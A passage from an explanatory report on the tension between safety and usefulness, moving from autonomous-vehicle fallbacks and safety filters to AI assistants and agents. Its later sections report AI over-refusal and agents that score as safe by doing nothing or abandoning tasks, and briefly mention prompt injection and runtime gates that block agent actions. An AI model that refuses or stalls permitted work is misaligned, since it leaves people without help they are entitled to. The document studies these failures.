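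The method in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* guarantees *legal safety*, meaning that the car causes no accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. When the car brakes in its own lane, the method ignores the vehicles behind it, because the law requires them to keep their distance. Stopping in a motorway lane can therefore be acceptable, as it can under Mobileye's rules. Authorities could set a stricter standard by requiring the prediction to cover more behaviours of other road users, but the method would then reject more plans.

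*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tries to reduce the remaining caution by replacing fixed worst-case bounds with reachable sets that the car learns online. Learned sets can be smaller, which leaves the car more room to drive, but a guarantee based on them holds only if they include what the other drivers actually do.

### When the car itself is broken

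Pek and Althoff's method protects against bad plans and unexpected behaviour by other road users. It relies on working brakes, steering and sensors, so a hardware fault can also prevent the fallback manoeuvre.

Stolte and colleagues describe *Safe Halt*, an emergency system from the German research project UNICAR*agil* that takes over when the main driving software fails. While the main software is working, it continually sends Safe Halt an emergency path to a stopping place and a maximum speed for each point along it. If the main software fails, Safe Halt follows the last path it received and adjusts only the speed to avoid obstacles, which it detects with a separate perception system. It does not have to understand the traffic or choose a destination.

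The description includes no backup for two parts of this design. One is the switch that chooses between the normal and emergency trajectories, which must itself be fail-operational. The other is the choice of stopping place, which the main software makes before it fails. Stolte and colleagues assume that this place is a safe state and say that proving it needs further research.

Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving*, consider severe mechanical faults such as the loss of power steering. They say earlier work concentrated on single, mild faults. Their system detects a fault, locates it and estimates its size. It feeds the result into the model that the controller uses to plan, so if the diagnosis is correct, the controller plans for a car that steers badly. For a car in a line of vehicles using adaptive cruise control,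 they compared several ways to reach a safe state, which differed in safety and in how long the manoeuvre took.

### What it costs, and when a plain stop is better

Duplicating a part increases the total number of failures. In the fleet of a million cars, a single steering channel would fail 4,000 times a year, but with two channels a first failure would occur 8,000 times. If each car stopped in its lane after a first failure, the second channel would prevent thousands of losses of steering but cause thousands of additional stops. The design provides its full benefit only if the car uses the remaining channel to reach a safer place to stop.

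Full performance after a fault also costs more than reduced performance. In the steering example, the fail-operational version needs 200 units of installed torque and the fail-degraded version needs 120. *A Fail-safe Architecture for Automated Driving* proposes a lightweight design for checking planned trajectories, partly to avoid too much redundancy. Since common-cause failures limit how much a copy helps, the money may be better spent on a simpler, different backup.

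Whether a system should stop or continue after a part fails depends on how reliable the remaining parts are. In the earlier motorway example, the 40-second drive to the shoulder was justified if its risk was no more than 4.6%. Even if every failure of the remaining channel caused a collision, a healthy channel with λ = 10⁻⁵ would be far below that limit, with about a one in 10 million chance of failing during the drive. A damaged channel that would last only 15 minutes on average would still be just within the limit.

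If waiting on the shoulder carries a 0.25% risk, finishing a 3-hour trip is justified only if the remaining channel has less than a 0.25% chance of failing in that time, so it would have to last more than 1,200 hours on average. A healthy spare easily meets that, but one exposed to the same water or built from the same bad batch of chips as the failed channel may not. Unless the car can rule out a common cause, it should stop at the first good place.

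A plain stop is also better when the fault may have destroyed the information needed to continue, as in the Cruise accident.

For many machines, stopping after a fault is clearly better than continuing, because a standstill stays safe without power, sensors or software. A lathe, for example, can have a brake that electricity holds open, with springs that close it and stop the lathe when the power is cut. A second controller could keep the lathe turning through a fault, but it would add cost and new ways to fail, and the operator would be safer with the brake.

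## How can a specification demand usefulness as well as safety?

A spare channel or a backup controller lets a machine act after a fault, but ordinary safety rules don't require it to. Mitsch and colleagues remark that it is easy to design a controller that is only safe, because it never moves, or only live, because it drives at full speed towards its goal and ignores every obstacle. It is hard to prove that the same controller has both properties, because liveness requires motion and safety restricts it.

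They add that in practice it is often enough to prove that the robot is safe and test that it gets its work done. But they also set out to prove that their safe robots can reach a destination, because tests cover only the circumstances that somebody tried.

### Proving that a robot arrives

Their first liveness theorem concerns a robot that drives along a straight line to a waypoint and stops there. The goal is a stretch of floor of length 2Δg with the waypoint at its centre, since no real robot stops at an exact point. Near the goal, the robot keeps to an approach speed Vg, which has to satisfy

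Vgε + Vg²/2b < 2Δg

where, as in their safety rules, ε is the longest time between decisions and b is the braking. The left-hand side describes the worst case. A robot that has only just failed to reach the goal region at one decision enters it at speed Vg and covers up to Vgε metres before it can decide again. It then needs another Vg²/2b metres to stop. If the region is shorter than that, the robot may drive out of the far end.

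With b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s, as in the earlier table, an approach speed of 0.5 m/s needs 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 m, so a 40 cm goal region is long enough. An approach speed of 1 m/s needs 1 m.

The theorem states that no run of the model ever passes the far end of the goal region and that at least one run enters it. The proof of the second claim counts how many decision periods the robot would need to reach the region at its present speed, and shows that this number can fall by one each period. Liveness proofs need a shrinking quantity of this kind. The theorem assumes that the robot starts at rest outside the region, that its engine and brakes work, and that nobody else is there.

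The second claim is weaker than it sounds. The model lets the robot brake at any time and stay where it is once it has stopped, so a robot that never leaves its starting point also follows the model. The theorem shows only that this robot could have arrived. Mitsch and colleagues close the gap with a stricter controller, which may no longer brake or wait unconditionally and accelerates fully whenever it can do so without overshooting. Every run of the stricter model ends with the robot stopped in the goal region before a deadline T, provided that

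T > Vg/A + L/Vg + Vg/b + ε

for a robot that starts from rest at a distance L from the region and can accelerate at A. The terms are the time to reach the approach speed, the time to drive there, the time to brake, and one decision period of slack. From 10 m away, with A = 1 m/s² and the other numbers above, this comes to 0.5 + 20 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 21.5 seconds.

Other agents make the proof harder, because an obstacle that may do anything can always keep the robot from its goal. It could block one path, then move to block the next one the robot plans. Mitsch and colleagues therefore say that a liveness theorem has to state which behaviour of other agents the robot must handle. Their theorem about a crossing assumes that the obstacle always moves at a minimum speed Vmin or faster. Under that assumption, the robot can get across, and no run contains a collision.

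The crossing theorem also has a version with a deadline. Suppose the obstacle is 20 m short of the crossing point and never moves slower than 0.5 m/s, so it passes that point within 40 seconds. A robot waiting 8 m short of the same point may then need half a second to notice and 4 seconds to cover the distance, so it can meet any deadline longer than 44.5 seconds.

Without a deadline, the theorem holds for every positive Vmin, however small. If the obstacle might move at only 1 mm/s, the robot still crosses eventually, but it may have to wait five and a half hours.

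### What can a specification ask for?

The theorems about the waypoint and the crossing use several forms of requirement, and control engineers use others. The table applies the main ones to a robot that carries parcels from a storeroom to a front door.

| Form | Example | Could a robot that never moves meet it? | When would an observer notice a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible progress | Some run of the model reaches the door | Yes, if the model also allows it to move | Never, by watching the robot |
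| Eventual progress | The robot reaches the door at some point | No | Never |
| Response within a deadline | The robot reaches the door within 5 minutes of getting a parcel | Only if it never gets a parcel | After 5 minutes |
| Reach-avoid | The robot reaches the door within 5 minutes and touches nobody on the way | No | At the first contact, or after 5 minutes |
| Recurrence | Whenever the robot leaves the storeroom, it is back within 10 minutes | Yes, in the storeroom | 10 minutes after it leaves |

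Requiring that a task "eventually" finish is often too weak because it allows any delay, even those of the robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout. A deadline fixes this, but the designer must then know how long the task can take in bad conditions, which is why the 44.5-second figure above depends on Vmin.

A reach-avoid requirement combines safety and usefulness by requiring the robot to reach its destination and avoid contact until it arrives. It doesn't forbid contact after that, so a designer who also cares about the journey back has to add a safety rule that always applies.

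*Filtering for Liveness* (2026) describes *recurrence* as a type of liveness in which a system may leave a set of states as long as it returns within a fixed time. The time limit makes this formally a safety property, like the 90-second limit on a red light. A robot that never leaves the set also complies, so recurrence requires work only if the designer chooses the sets well. For example, requiring the parcel robot to be in the storeroom at least once every 10 minutes, and at the door at least once every 10 minutes, would force it to travel between them.

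### When the rule itself allows nothing

A specification can also fail because nobody could follow it. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, expressed Mobileye's rules for self-driving cars mathematically and posed problems about them for verification software. They point out that the simplest policy that makes every system safe is the logical constant "false", which allows no behaviour and therefore no accidents.

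Their first liveness problem is therefore to show that at least one pattern of traffic follows the policy. But no driver can reproduce a pattern exactly, so they also define *robust liveness*. A policy has it if some pattern of traffic follows the policy and so does every pattern within some margin greater than zero of that one.

Even robust liveness is only a minimum requirement, because a policy under which no car ever moves can satisfy it with an unlimited margin. Roohi and colleagues suggest adding two requirements. Every car should eventually pass any given point along the road, and there should always be a later period in which all cars are moving at the same time. Without the second requirement, a policy could satisfy the specification by moving one car at a time.

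Both additions are still "eventually" requirements, and traffic can meet them while making almost no progress. Suppose every car has travelled ln(1 + t) metres after t seconds. Each car keeps moving and eventually passes every point on the road, but it covers only about 17 m in the first year. Requiring a minimum average speed would rule this out. Roohi and colleagues say that no formal procedure can settle which conditions to add, and that designers have to rely on experience or simulation.

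As Roohi and colleagues read Mobileye's original text, a car that had to stop because it was too close to the one in front could never move forward again. They dropped this restriction from their version. None of the automatic verification tools they surveyed could express the problems they had posed.

### Checking that a proof is not empty

*Vacuity detection* is one check that can catch such defects before anyone builds the system. A model checker, a program that examines every run of a model, first verifies a rule. It then tests a stricter version in which part of the rule has been replaced. If the stricter version also holds, the part that was replaced made no difference to the proof.

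Passive safety requires that if the robot is moving, its distance from every obstacle is greater than zero. Replacing the distance requirement with a statement that is always false turns the rule into "the robot never moves". If a robot satisfies this stricter rule, its proof of passive safety was vacuous, because the robot never had to keep its distance from anything. A robot that sometimes drives breaks the stricter rule, so its proof had to show that it keeps its distance while moving.

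The same method works on the junction, where the rule was that the east–west light is not green or the north–south light is not green. Deleting the second half leaves the rule "the east–west light is never green", which the dead junction obeys and the alternating junction breaks.

Researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory developed vacuity detection for chip designs in the 1990s. They reported that typically about a fifth of the rules passed vacuously on the first check of a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule or the model of the surroundings. But the check shows only that the system triggered the rule at least once. A junction that gives each road one green light and then stays red for ever would pass.

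Even if some runs satisfy a specification, it is *realisable* only if some controller can meet it whatever the controller's surroundings do. Suppose a robot must enter a strip of floor within 60 seconds, but never while somebody is on it. Some runs satisfy both rules, for example one in which the strip is empty from the start. But no controller can guarantee both, because people may occupy the strip for the full 60 seconds.

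Software can test whether a specification is realisable by treating it as a game between the controller and its surroundings and looking for a winning strategy for the controller. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that, for the temporal logic in common use, the computation can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, so engineers often use simpler forms of specification.

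If the designer assumes that the strip is free at least once every 30 seconds, a controller that enters at the first gap meets the specification. But the assumption creates a new loophole. The robot has to cross only if people leave gaps, so it can meet the specification without crossing by parking where it traps somebody on the strip, which makes the assumption false. The designer therefore has to check that the controller can't make the assumption false.

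Factory automation uses similar checks. In *supervisory control*, a theory Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, a supervisor watches the events in a plant and can forbid some, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. The designer marks the states in which the plant has completed its work. A supervisor is *non-blocking* if, from every state the plant can reach under the supervisor's control, some sequence of events leads to a marked state.

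For example, suppose two robots share a drill and a clamp, and each needs both tools for its job. One picks up the drill first, and the other picks up the clamp first. The safety rule is that two robots never hold the same tool at the same time. If each robot is holding its first tool, both wait for ever without breaking the rule. A non-blocking supervisor prevents this by making one robot wait until the other has finished.

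A supervisor that forbids everything it can may also be non-blocking, because designers usually mark the initial idle state as one in which all work is complete. In the theory, the goal is therefore a supervisor that forbids as little as possible. Ramadge and Wonham proved that if the supervisor can observe every event, a least restrictive supervisor exists whenever any suitable one does.

### Filters that change as little as possible

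*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) gives the two conditions that computer scientists most often impose on a program that monitors another. *Soundness* requires that everything the monitor lets through obeys the rule. *Transparency* requires that the monitor leave a program's behaviour unchanged if it already obeys the rule. A monitor that blocks everything is sound but not transparent, because it also blocks behaviour that obeys the rule.

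For a machine that moves continuously, the equivalent is to pick the safe command closest to the planner's command. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls this a "minimally invasive projection problem". If the planner's command is already safe, the machine uses it unchanged.

The filter also needs a *control barrier function* h to test whether a command is safe. This function assigns each state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter accepts a command only if h falls no faster than αh per second, where the designer chooses α. Near the edge h is small, so it can fall only slowly, and at the edge it cannot fall at all.

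If h is the distance to a wall in metres and α is 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 m/s from 2 m away and at up to 0.2 m/s from 20 cm away. With α = 0.2 per second, the limit at 2 m is 0.4 m/s. If the planner commands 1 m/s at that point, the first filter allows it and the second does not. Each filter changes only the commands that fail its test, so what counts as minimal intervention depends on α. With a very small α, the robot barely moves towards anything.

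Sometimes no command passes the test. The car 25 m from a wall at 20 m/s needed stronger brakes than it had, so a filter would have found no safe command. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests that show in advance whether a machine's limits can rule out every safe command. They also construct a filter that always has a safe command available if the system starts in a region that the tests certify. Their results cover systems with linear equations of motion, which leaves out many robots.

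### A robot stuck behind an obstacle

A filter can also stop a robot that could safely keep moving. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) demonstrate this in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* with a point robot that can move in any direction on a plane. Its goal is at (0, 0). A round obstacle centred at (0, 3), with a radius of 1.5, lies between the goal and a robot approaching from above.

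The program that steers the robot uses two functions:

- V = 3x² + ½y² measures how far the robot is from its goal. A sideways error counts six times as much as a vertical one.
- h is the barrier function, which is zero at the edge of the obstacle.

At every moment the program computes the smallest command that makes V fall at a certain rate and keeps h from falling too fast. If the two conditions conflict, the program may relax the first, with a penalty, but never the second.

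Suppose the robot comes straight down and reaches the top of the obstacle at (0, 4.5). Moving down would reduce V but violate the barrier condition. Moving sideways is safe, but it doesn't reduce V at first, and the controller's objective penalizes all movement. Standing still minimizes that objective, so the robot stays there forever.

A small push doesn't free the robot. At an angle of θ radians round the edge from the top, V is about 10.1 + 3.4θ² for small θ, so V rises on both sides and the robot slides back. The same happens if the robot touches the edge anywhere within about 66° of the top. In the simulations, even a robot that started well to one side, at (4, 4), failed to reach the goal.

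The weights in V cause the trap. If sideways and vertical errors counted equally, V would be about 10.1 − 2.3θ² near the top, and any small push would send the robot round the obstacle. In this example, the robot gets stuck if sideways errors count more than three times as much as vertical ones.

Unlike the robots that freeze among pedestrians, this one can still make movements that its program accepts as safe. It stops because it gains nothing from the first step in any of those directions.

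Reis and colleagues repair the program by letting it rotate V around the goal, like an oval dish on a table. An additional barrier keeps the direction in which V falls fastest from pointing straight into the obstacle when the robot is near it. At the top of the obstacle, V then falls towards one side, and the robot goes round. They prove that no resting point remains on the edge, and in their simulations the robots reach the goal. But as Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) point out in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, the proof assumes that the enlarged program always has a solution.

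Tan and Dimarogonas change the program in a different way that needs no new assumptions. Their version removes all false resting points that are not on the edge, and one type of those that are. It also ensures that a robot that starts close enough to the goal settles there, but a robot can still get stuck at the other type of resting point on the edge.

No continuous controller can remove the problem completely. Robots that share such a controller and start near each other follow nearby paths. If a ring of these robots started around the obstacle at the same moment and all reached the goal, the ring would have to shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle. That is impossible, just as a rubber band around a post cannot shrink to a point beside it. So at least one starting point never leads to the goal. Designers can make such points so rare that a real robot never stays on one, or add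 an abrupt rule such as "pass on the left", which makes the controller discontinuous.

A safety filter can create false resting points even without obstacles. In an example from *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025), the robot can move in any direction and only has to stay inside a convex, bounded area, yet the filter creates two. The paper also studies filtered systems that circle for ever or drift away without limit, so proving that a robot has no false resting points doesn't prove that it reaches its goal.

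Another approach is to make the filter enforce progress too. *Filtering for Liveness* builds on filters that check whether a backup controller could still bring the system to a known safe region, much as Sha's monitor does for the car and the wall. For recurrence, the idea is to let the system move freely as long as it can still return in time. Enforcing recurrence with little interference remains difficult, according to the paper.

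### What a gate that only blocks can enforce

Robots move continuously, but a program that sends emails or payments takes separate steps, and a monitor can approve or stop each one. Khoury and Hallé summarise research on such monitors. Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only abort the program can enforce exactly the safety properties. Jay Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor can enforce more, including some liveness properties, if it can delay actions until it has verified that they belong to an acceptable run.

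A monitor can hold back an action only if nobody outside the system is waiting for it. It cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it, because the recipient cannot reply until the email is sent.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents that use tools such as email and bank transfers. A *gate* examines each action before the agent carries it out, and allows, blocks or replaces it. When the gate blocks an action, the paper's model records a null action in its place, then deletes all null actions before checking the record against the policy. Blocking therefore adds nothing that could break a rule, so it is safe by definition if the history was already acceptable.

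The proof about the idle run had to assume that repeating a state does no harm, but Ray's model already removes repeated states. He acknowledges that the model ignores how a block affects the agent, for example by delaying it or prompting new attempts, and says that these effects belong in a richer model.

His main theorem about gates is that a gate can be both sound and transparent for a policy only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise each forbidden step before it happens. "Never transfer more than $1,000 a day to one person" is such a policy, because a gate can enforce it by keeping a running total for each person and day. The theorem assumes that the gate can get correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains private data.

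A gate cannot enforce the policy "every payment is eventually confirmed" if it must also be transparent, meaning that it does not interfere with agents that comply. If the gate allows a payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and the gate can neither recall the money nor force the agent to act. If the gate blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that might have been about to confirm. Blocking every payment would satisfy the policy, because there would be no payments left to confirm, but the gate would not be transparent.

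Adding a deadline makes the policy enforceable in theory. For example, "a confirmation must be among the five actions after each payment" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by letting four other actions through and then blocking everything except the confirmation. But if the agent never confirms, the gate keeps blocking, so there is never a fifth action to break the rule. This counts as safe in the model, even though someone is still waiting for a confirmation.

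The software that a gate uses to judge actions is also imperfect. Ray gives a statistical guarantee that allows for its errors. The designer collects examples of forbidden actions and sets the gate's threshold so that only a small share of them gets through. If that share is at most δ/H and an agent takes up to H steps in an episode, the chance that the episode contains a violation is at most δ. The guarantee assumes that the forbidden actions in real use resemble the examples.

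A gate that blocks everything meets this guarantee for any δ, and calibration may result in this setting. Suppose H is 20 and δ is 5%, so the gate may let through at most 0.25% of forbidden actions. The standard calibration method allows for one unseen failure beyond the n examples, so 1/(n + 1) must be at most 0.0025 even when the gate catches every example. With fewer than 399 examples, only blocking everything meets the guarantee under this method.

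A specification for a gate therefore needs a second limit, on the share of harmless actions that the gate may block. A gate that blocks everything fails because it blocks all the harmless actions too. The two limits can't both be as low as the designer likes. Ray shows that, for a single decision based on given information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of wrongly blocked actions. No gate can meet a specification that demands a lower rate without better information.

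The second number still limits only the gate and requires nothing of the agent. An agent that proposes nothing passes both tests, because it gives the gate no harmless action to block. Only a requirement on the agent's own work, such as a deadline for finishing a task, would count its inactivity as a failure.

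## Is refusing or halting the safe choice for an AI assistant or agent?

An assistant that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, just as an agent that does nothing gives its gate nothing to block. Language models now work both as assistants that answer questions and as agents that edit files, run commands and spend money. An assistant can decline a request, and an agent can decline a task, stop partway through it or ask a person what to do. Many safety measures count all of these as harmless.

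### Safe but useless

*Safe but useless*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the objection that some safety measures make a system safe only when designers apply them so strictly that the system is no longer useful. The article compares this to wrapping scissors' blades in foam rubber, which prevents them from cutting people but also from cutting paper.

Arbital's AI example is a superintelligent system whose only output is a "yes" signal that some mathematical theorem can be proved from the standard axioms. A separate program checks each proof, which enforces the safety property that every "yes" is correct. But the checker cannot make the system produce a proof, so the system could withhold one it has found. Arbital adds that even honest answers would be of little help, because nobody knows how to avert a catastrophe by learning which theorems are provable.

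The article recommends a rock as the ideal model for a mathematical study of safe but useless agents. The model assumes that nobody needs the rock's help and that the rock isn't somewhere it could cause harm, such as a motorway lane.

The equivalent for an assistant is to answer every question with "I don't know", which *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes as harmless but useless. An earlier Anthropic assistant had moved some way in this direction because the crowdworkers who rated its answers during training rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. It often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could go on giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper's aim was to train an assistant that still refuses unethical requests but always explains why.

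### Counting unnecessary refusals

Researchers call refusing a harmless request *over-refusal*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. Because the words resemble a threat to a snake, a model that has learned to reject violent requests may reject this one too.

Two early benchmarks test whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound harmful. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are not. Across more than two dozen models, those that rejected a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to reject a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost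 0.9. Language models wrote and checked the OR-Bench prompts, so some of the "harmless" labels are debatable.

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits models for both over-refusal and harmful compliance across several families of benchmarks, because a low rate of one error is hard to interpret without knowing the rate of the other.

The results depend on what counts as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) had human evaluators also count a reply as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core information, or if it focused on risks instead of addressing the request. A test that only searched for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss these replies, and developers could improve their scores by making models vaguer.

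Combining the two error rates into one number is also harder than it looks. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tests models on 500 harmless requests and on StrongREJECT, a collection of 313 harmful ones. It compares methods by their *F1 score*:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of refusals that were justified, and recall is the share of harmful requests that the model refused. A model that refuses everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 313/813, or about 38%, so its F1 score is 0.56. A model that answers every harmless request but refuses only 38% of the harmful ones gets the same score. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, refusing everything would score about 0.002. The refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests are therefore worth reading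 separately, and the paper reports both. Comparison is still difficult because one earlier training method, R2D, refuses most harmful requests but also many more harmless ones, while another, SafeChain, refuses fewer harmless requests but gives little protection. The paper's own method does better on balance but still refuses some harmless requests.

### What developers say about refusing

Before GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI trained its models to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that this works badly for questions with both honest and harmful uses, because the wording rarely reveals what the person intends. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with *safe completion* instead, which judges the answer and sets the reward to its helpfulness multiplied by its safety.

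Suppose graders score helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1, and the reward is the two scores multiplied together. Complete instructions for something dangerous might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which also gives 0. An answer that explains the general principle, leaves out the dangerous details and points to a professional source might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The refusal earns no more than the harmful answer, so the model is rewarded only for answers that are both helpful and safe to some degree. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, the method made its models more helpful, made them safer on questions that could have harmless or harmful uses, and made the remaining failures less severe.

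Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, revised in January 2026, describe the risks of excessive caution as just as real as the risks of harm. They say that failing to help usually has a downside, even when that downside is worth accepting. The document also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. These are in effect safety properties, because they restrict only what the model itself does, and refusing always satisfies all of them at once. The document adds that refusal is not automatically safe in other respects, and it leaves the downsides of inaction to judgement.

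The case for refusing is strongest where one answer could contribute to a very large harm. An assistant replies to the same question from many people, so its developer is choosing a policy for all of them. On average, answering does more harm than good if

q·u·H > (1 − q)·b

where

- q is the share of people asking who mean harm,
- u is the chance that the answer makes the difference to one of them,
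- H is the harm that this person would then do,
- b is the average benefit to an honest person.

Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask an AI assistant which common medicines are dangerous together means harm, and in 1% of those cases the answer leads to one death that would not otherwise have happened. That is one death per 100,000 answers. If the answer also saves one honest person in 10,000 from a fatal mistake, it saves about ten lives per 100,000 answers, so refusing would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

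Now suppose the question is how to make a virus more contagious. Only one person in a million who asks means harm, and the answer again makes the difference in 1% of those cases, but each time it does, a million people die. That works out to an expected one death per 100 answers. Honest researchers can also ask colleagues, so the answer is unlikely to benefit them enough to outweigh that harm, and refusing is right even though almost everyone who asks is honest.

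The numbers are invented, and real estimates of H could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. For information that anybody can find in a library, u is close to zero, which weakens the case for refusing. If the estimates are uncertain but the possible harm is enormous and irreversible, a firm rule against answering is easier to defend than a new calculation in each conversation, because a persuasive user could influence the calculation.

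### How does an agent that does nothing score?

ToolEmu, a 2023 test of agents in which a language model imitates the tools, included an agent that refuses every task. That agent had no safety failures, so it would have ranked first on that measure alone, but it was almost entirely unhelpful.

Recent benchmarks usually also report whether an agent finishes its work. The table applies some of their scoring rules to an imaginary agent that answers every request by asking the user what to do and then does nothing.

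| Benchmark | Its score on harm | Its score on useful work |
|---|---|---|
| *BARC-Bench* (2026), ordinary requests with risky consequences | Perfect: no violation in five attempts at any task | No credit, but the main score ignores this |
| *BLINDSPOT* (2026), long tasks with tools | Perfect: no unsafe completions | 0% of harmless tasks completed |
| *SkillHarness* (2026), agents that operate a computer | Perfect: no policy violations | 0% of tasks completed within policy |
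| *LEASH* (2026), robots | Perfect, if harm requires the robot to act | Mostly 0% |
| *RT-Safe* (2026), movement through a simulated world in real time | Not necessarily perfect | 0% of journeys completed safely |

The main score in *BARC-Bench* is the share of tasks on which all five attempts are free of violations. An agent that acts safely on 95% of attempts, each independent of the others, passes only 77% of tasks, while an agent that always asks passes all of them. *BARC-Bench* counts safe completions and deferrals separately, so a reader who looks at both can spot an agent that always asks.

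*LEASH* classifies each run as harm, safe success, or safe but incomplete. One category of tasks has no "safe but incomplete" outcome, so every run without harm counts as a success. If only the robot's own movements can cause harm in those tasks, a robot that stays switched off succeeds at all of them.

A single score for safe success has the opposite weakness, because it counts an unfinished task the same as a harmful one. Suppose two agents each finish 60 of 100 tasks safely. The first leaves the remaining 40 undone, and the second leaves 10 undone and causes harm in 30. Both have a safe success rate of 60%, so readers also need the rate of harm.

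*SkillHarness* compares the share of tasks an agent completes with the share it completes within policy, and interprets a large gap as a sign that the agent is safe but ineffective. But by the paper's formulas, the gap is the share of tasks the agent completed while breaking the policy. An idle agent completes no tasks, so its gap is zero.

The checks may not show whether a run was safe, so *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports the rate of confirmed safe successes both among all runs and among runs with a clear outcome. If 40 of 100 runs are confirmed safe successes and 20 are unclear, the rates are 40% and 50%. The lower rate is more cautious because it includes unclear runs in the total but doesn't count them as successes.

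Most of these rules count only harm that an agent's actions cause. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) assesses risks only from executed actions that visibly change the environment, so an agent cannot lose points for letting a deadline pass or ignoring a warning. *RT-Safe* is an exception. Its environment keeps changing while the model decides what to do, and it counts collisions during that time separately from collisions while the agent is carrying out an action. A model that takes 3 seconds over each of 20 decisions spends a minute of the journey deciding, and something could hit it during that time.

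Benchmarks also test for unnecessary caution within a task. For example, an attacker may hide an instruction in a web page or email that the agent reads. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) counts it as an unnecessary refusal if the agent then abandons a task it could still have completed. The best response is to ignore the hidden instruction and finish the user's work.

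AI systems can also refuse too rarely. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), some leading systems refused only 10% of the hazardous instructions in SafeAgentBench, a test for household robots. An agent may also refuse correctly at first, then carry out the unsafe action after further pressure. *BLINDSPOT* also measures how often this happens.

### Stopping halfway

Refusing a task at the start leaves things as they were, but stopping partway through may not, as when workers at a chemical plant near Seveso left a batch unfinished.

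Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoice through the bank and then records the payment in the company's accounts. If it halts between the two steps, the accounts still list the invoice as unpaid, and the next person or program to look may pay it again. Reversing the steps doesn't help, because a halt would then leave the supplier unpaid while the accounts list the invoice as paid. The accounts match the bank's records before the first step and after the second, but not in between. The proof that inaction is safe requires the agent to already be in an acceptable state, so it doesn't cover a halt between the steps.

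A half-finished data migration gets worse with time. Say an agent is moving 100,000 customer records to a new database and halts after 40,000. If the shop's website already uses the new database, 60,000 customers can't log in. If the website still uses the old one, the 40,000 copies become outdated as customers change their addresses.

Programmers have several ways to deal with interruptions:

- A **transaction** groups steps so that a database carries out all of them or none. It rarely works across organisations, such as a company and its bank.
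- A **saga** gives each step a second step that reverses it, such as a refund for a payment.
- An **outbox** stores the intention to act before the action, so that whoever resumes the task knows what may already have happened.
- An **idempotency key** is a unique number attached to a request. If the same payment request arrives twice, the bank carries it out once.

In its principles, Anthropic tells its models to raise concerns before they start a task rather than abandon it partway, because an incomplete action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. It compares this to a surgeon, who should decline a doubtful operation rather than stop midway.

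A safeguard against repeating steps can also bring work to a standstill. In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a control system for agents that write software. One agent coordinates, another changes the code, and another reviews the change. A program called the State Gateway keeps the official record of progress. It accepts a report only if the report's identifiers match the current task, the exact version of the code and the agent's role.

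The system uses an outbox to prevent duplicate work. If a request to start a task returns an error, the task may have started anyway, so the coordinator must look for the task instead of resending the request. It can continue safely only if it finds exactly one match. Otherwise the request stays blocked.

The evaluation used 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems from public software projects. Zhao and colleagues gave three setups 30 minutes for each task, and hidden tests then checked the resulting code.

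| Setup | Correct solutions | Official completions |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 | Not applicable |
| A coding agent and a reviewer | 11 of 19 | Not applicable |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

No LoopSkill run reached the official end of its workflow, although seven produced correct code. In three of the 19 runs, the outbox blocked a possible duplicate request, as designed, but the work stayed stuck because the system ran out of repair attempts before it could establish what had happened to the original request.

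Eight other runs failed because a report did not match the required format or identifiers. In several of them, the code existed and only the report was wrong. Six failed during setup, and two involved breaches of the procedure or of access rules. Zhao and colleagues propose that ordinary software fill in the identifiers, which the language models had to copy or choose. The software would also tell the agent whether a request has succeeded, is safe to send again, has produced duplicates or has an unknown outcome. They don't recommend loosening the checks.

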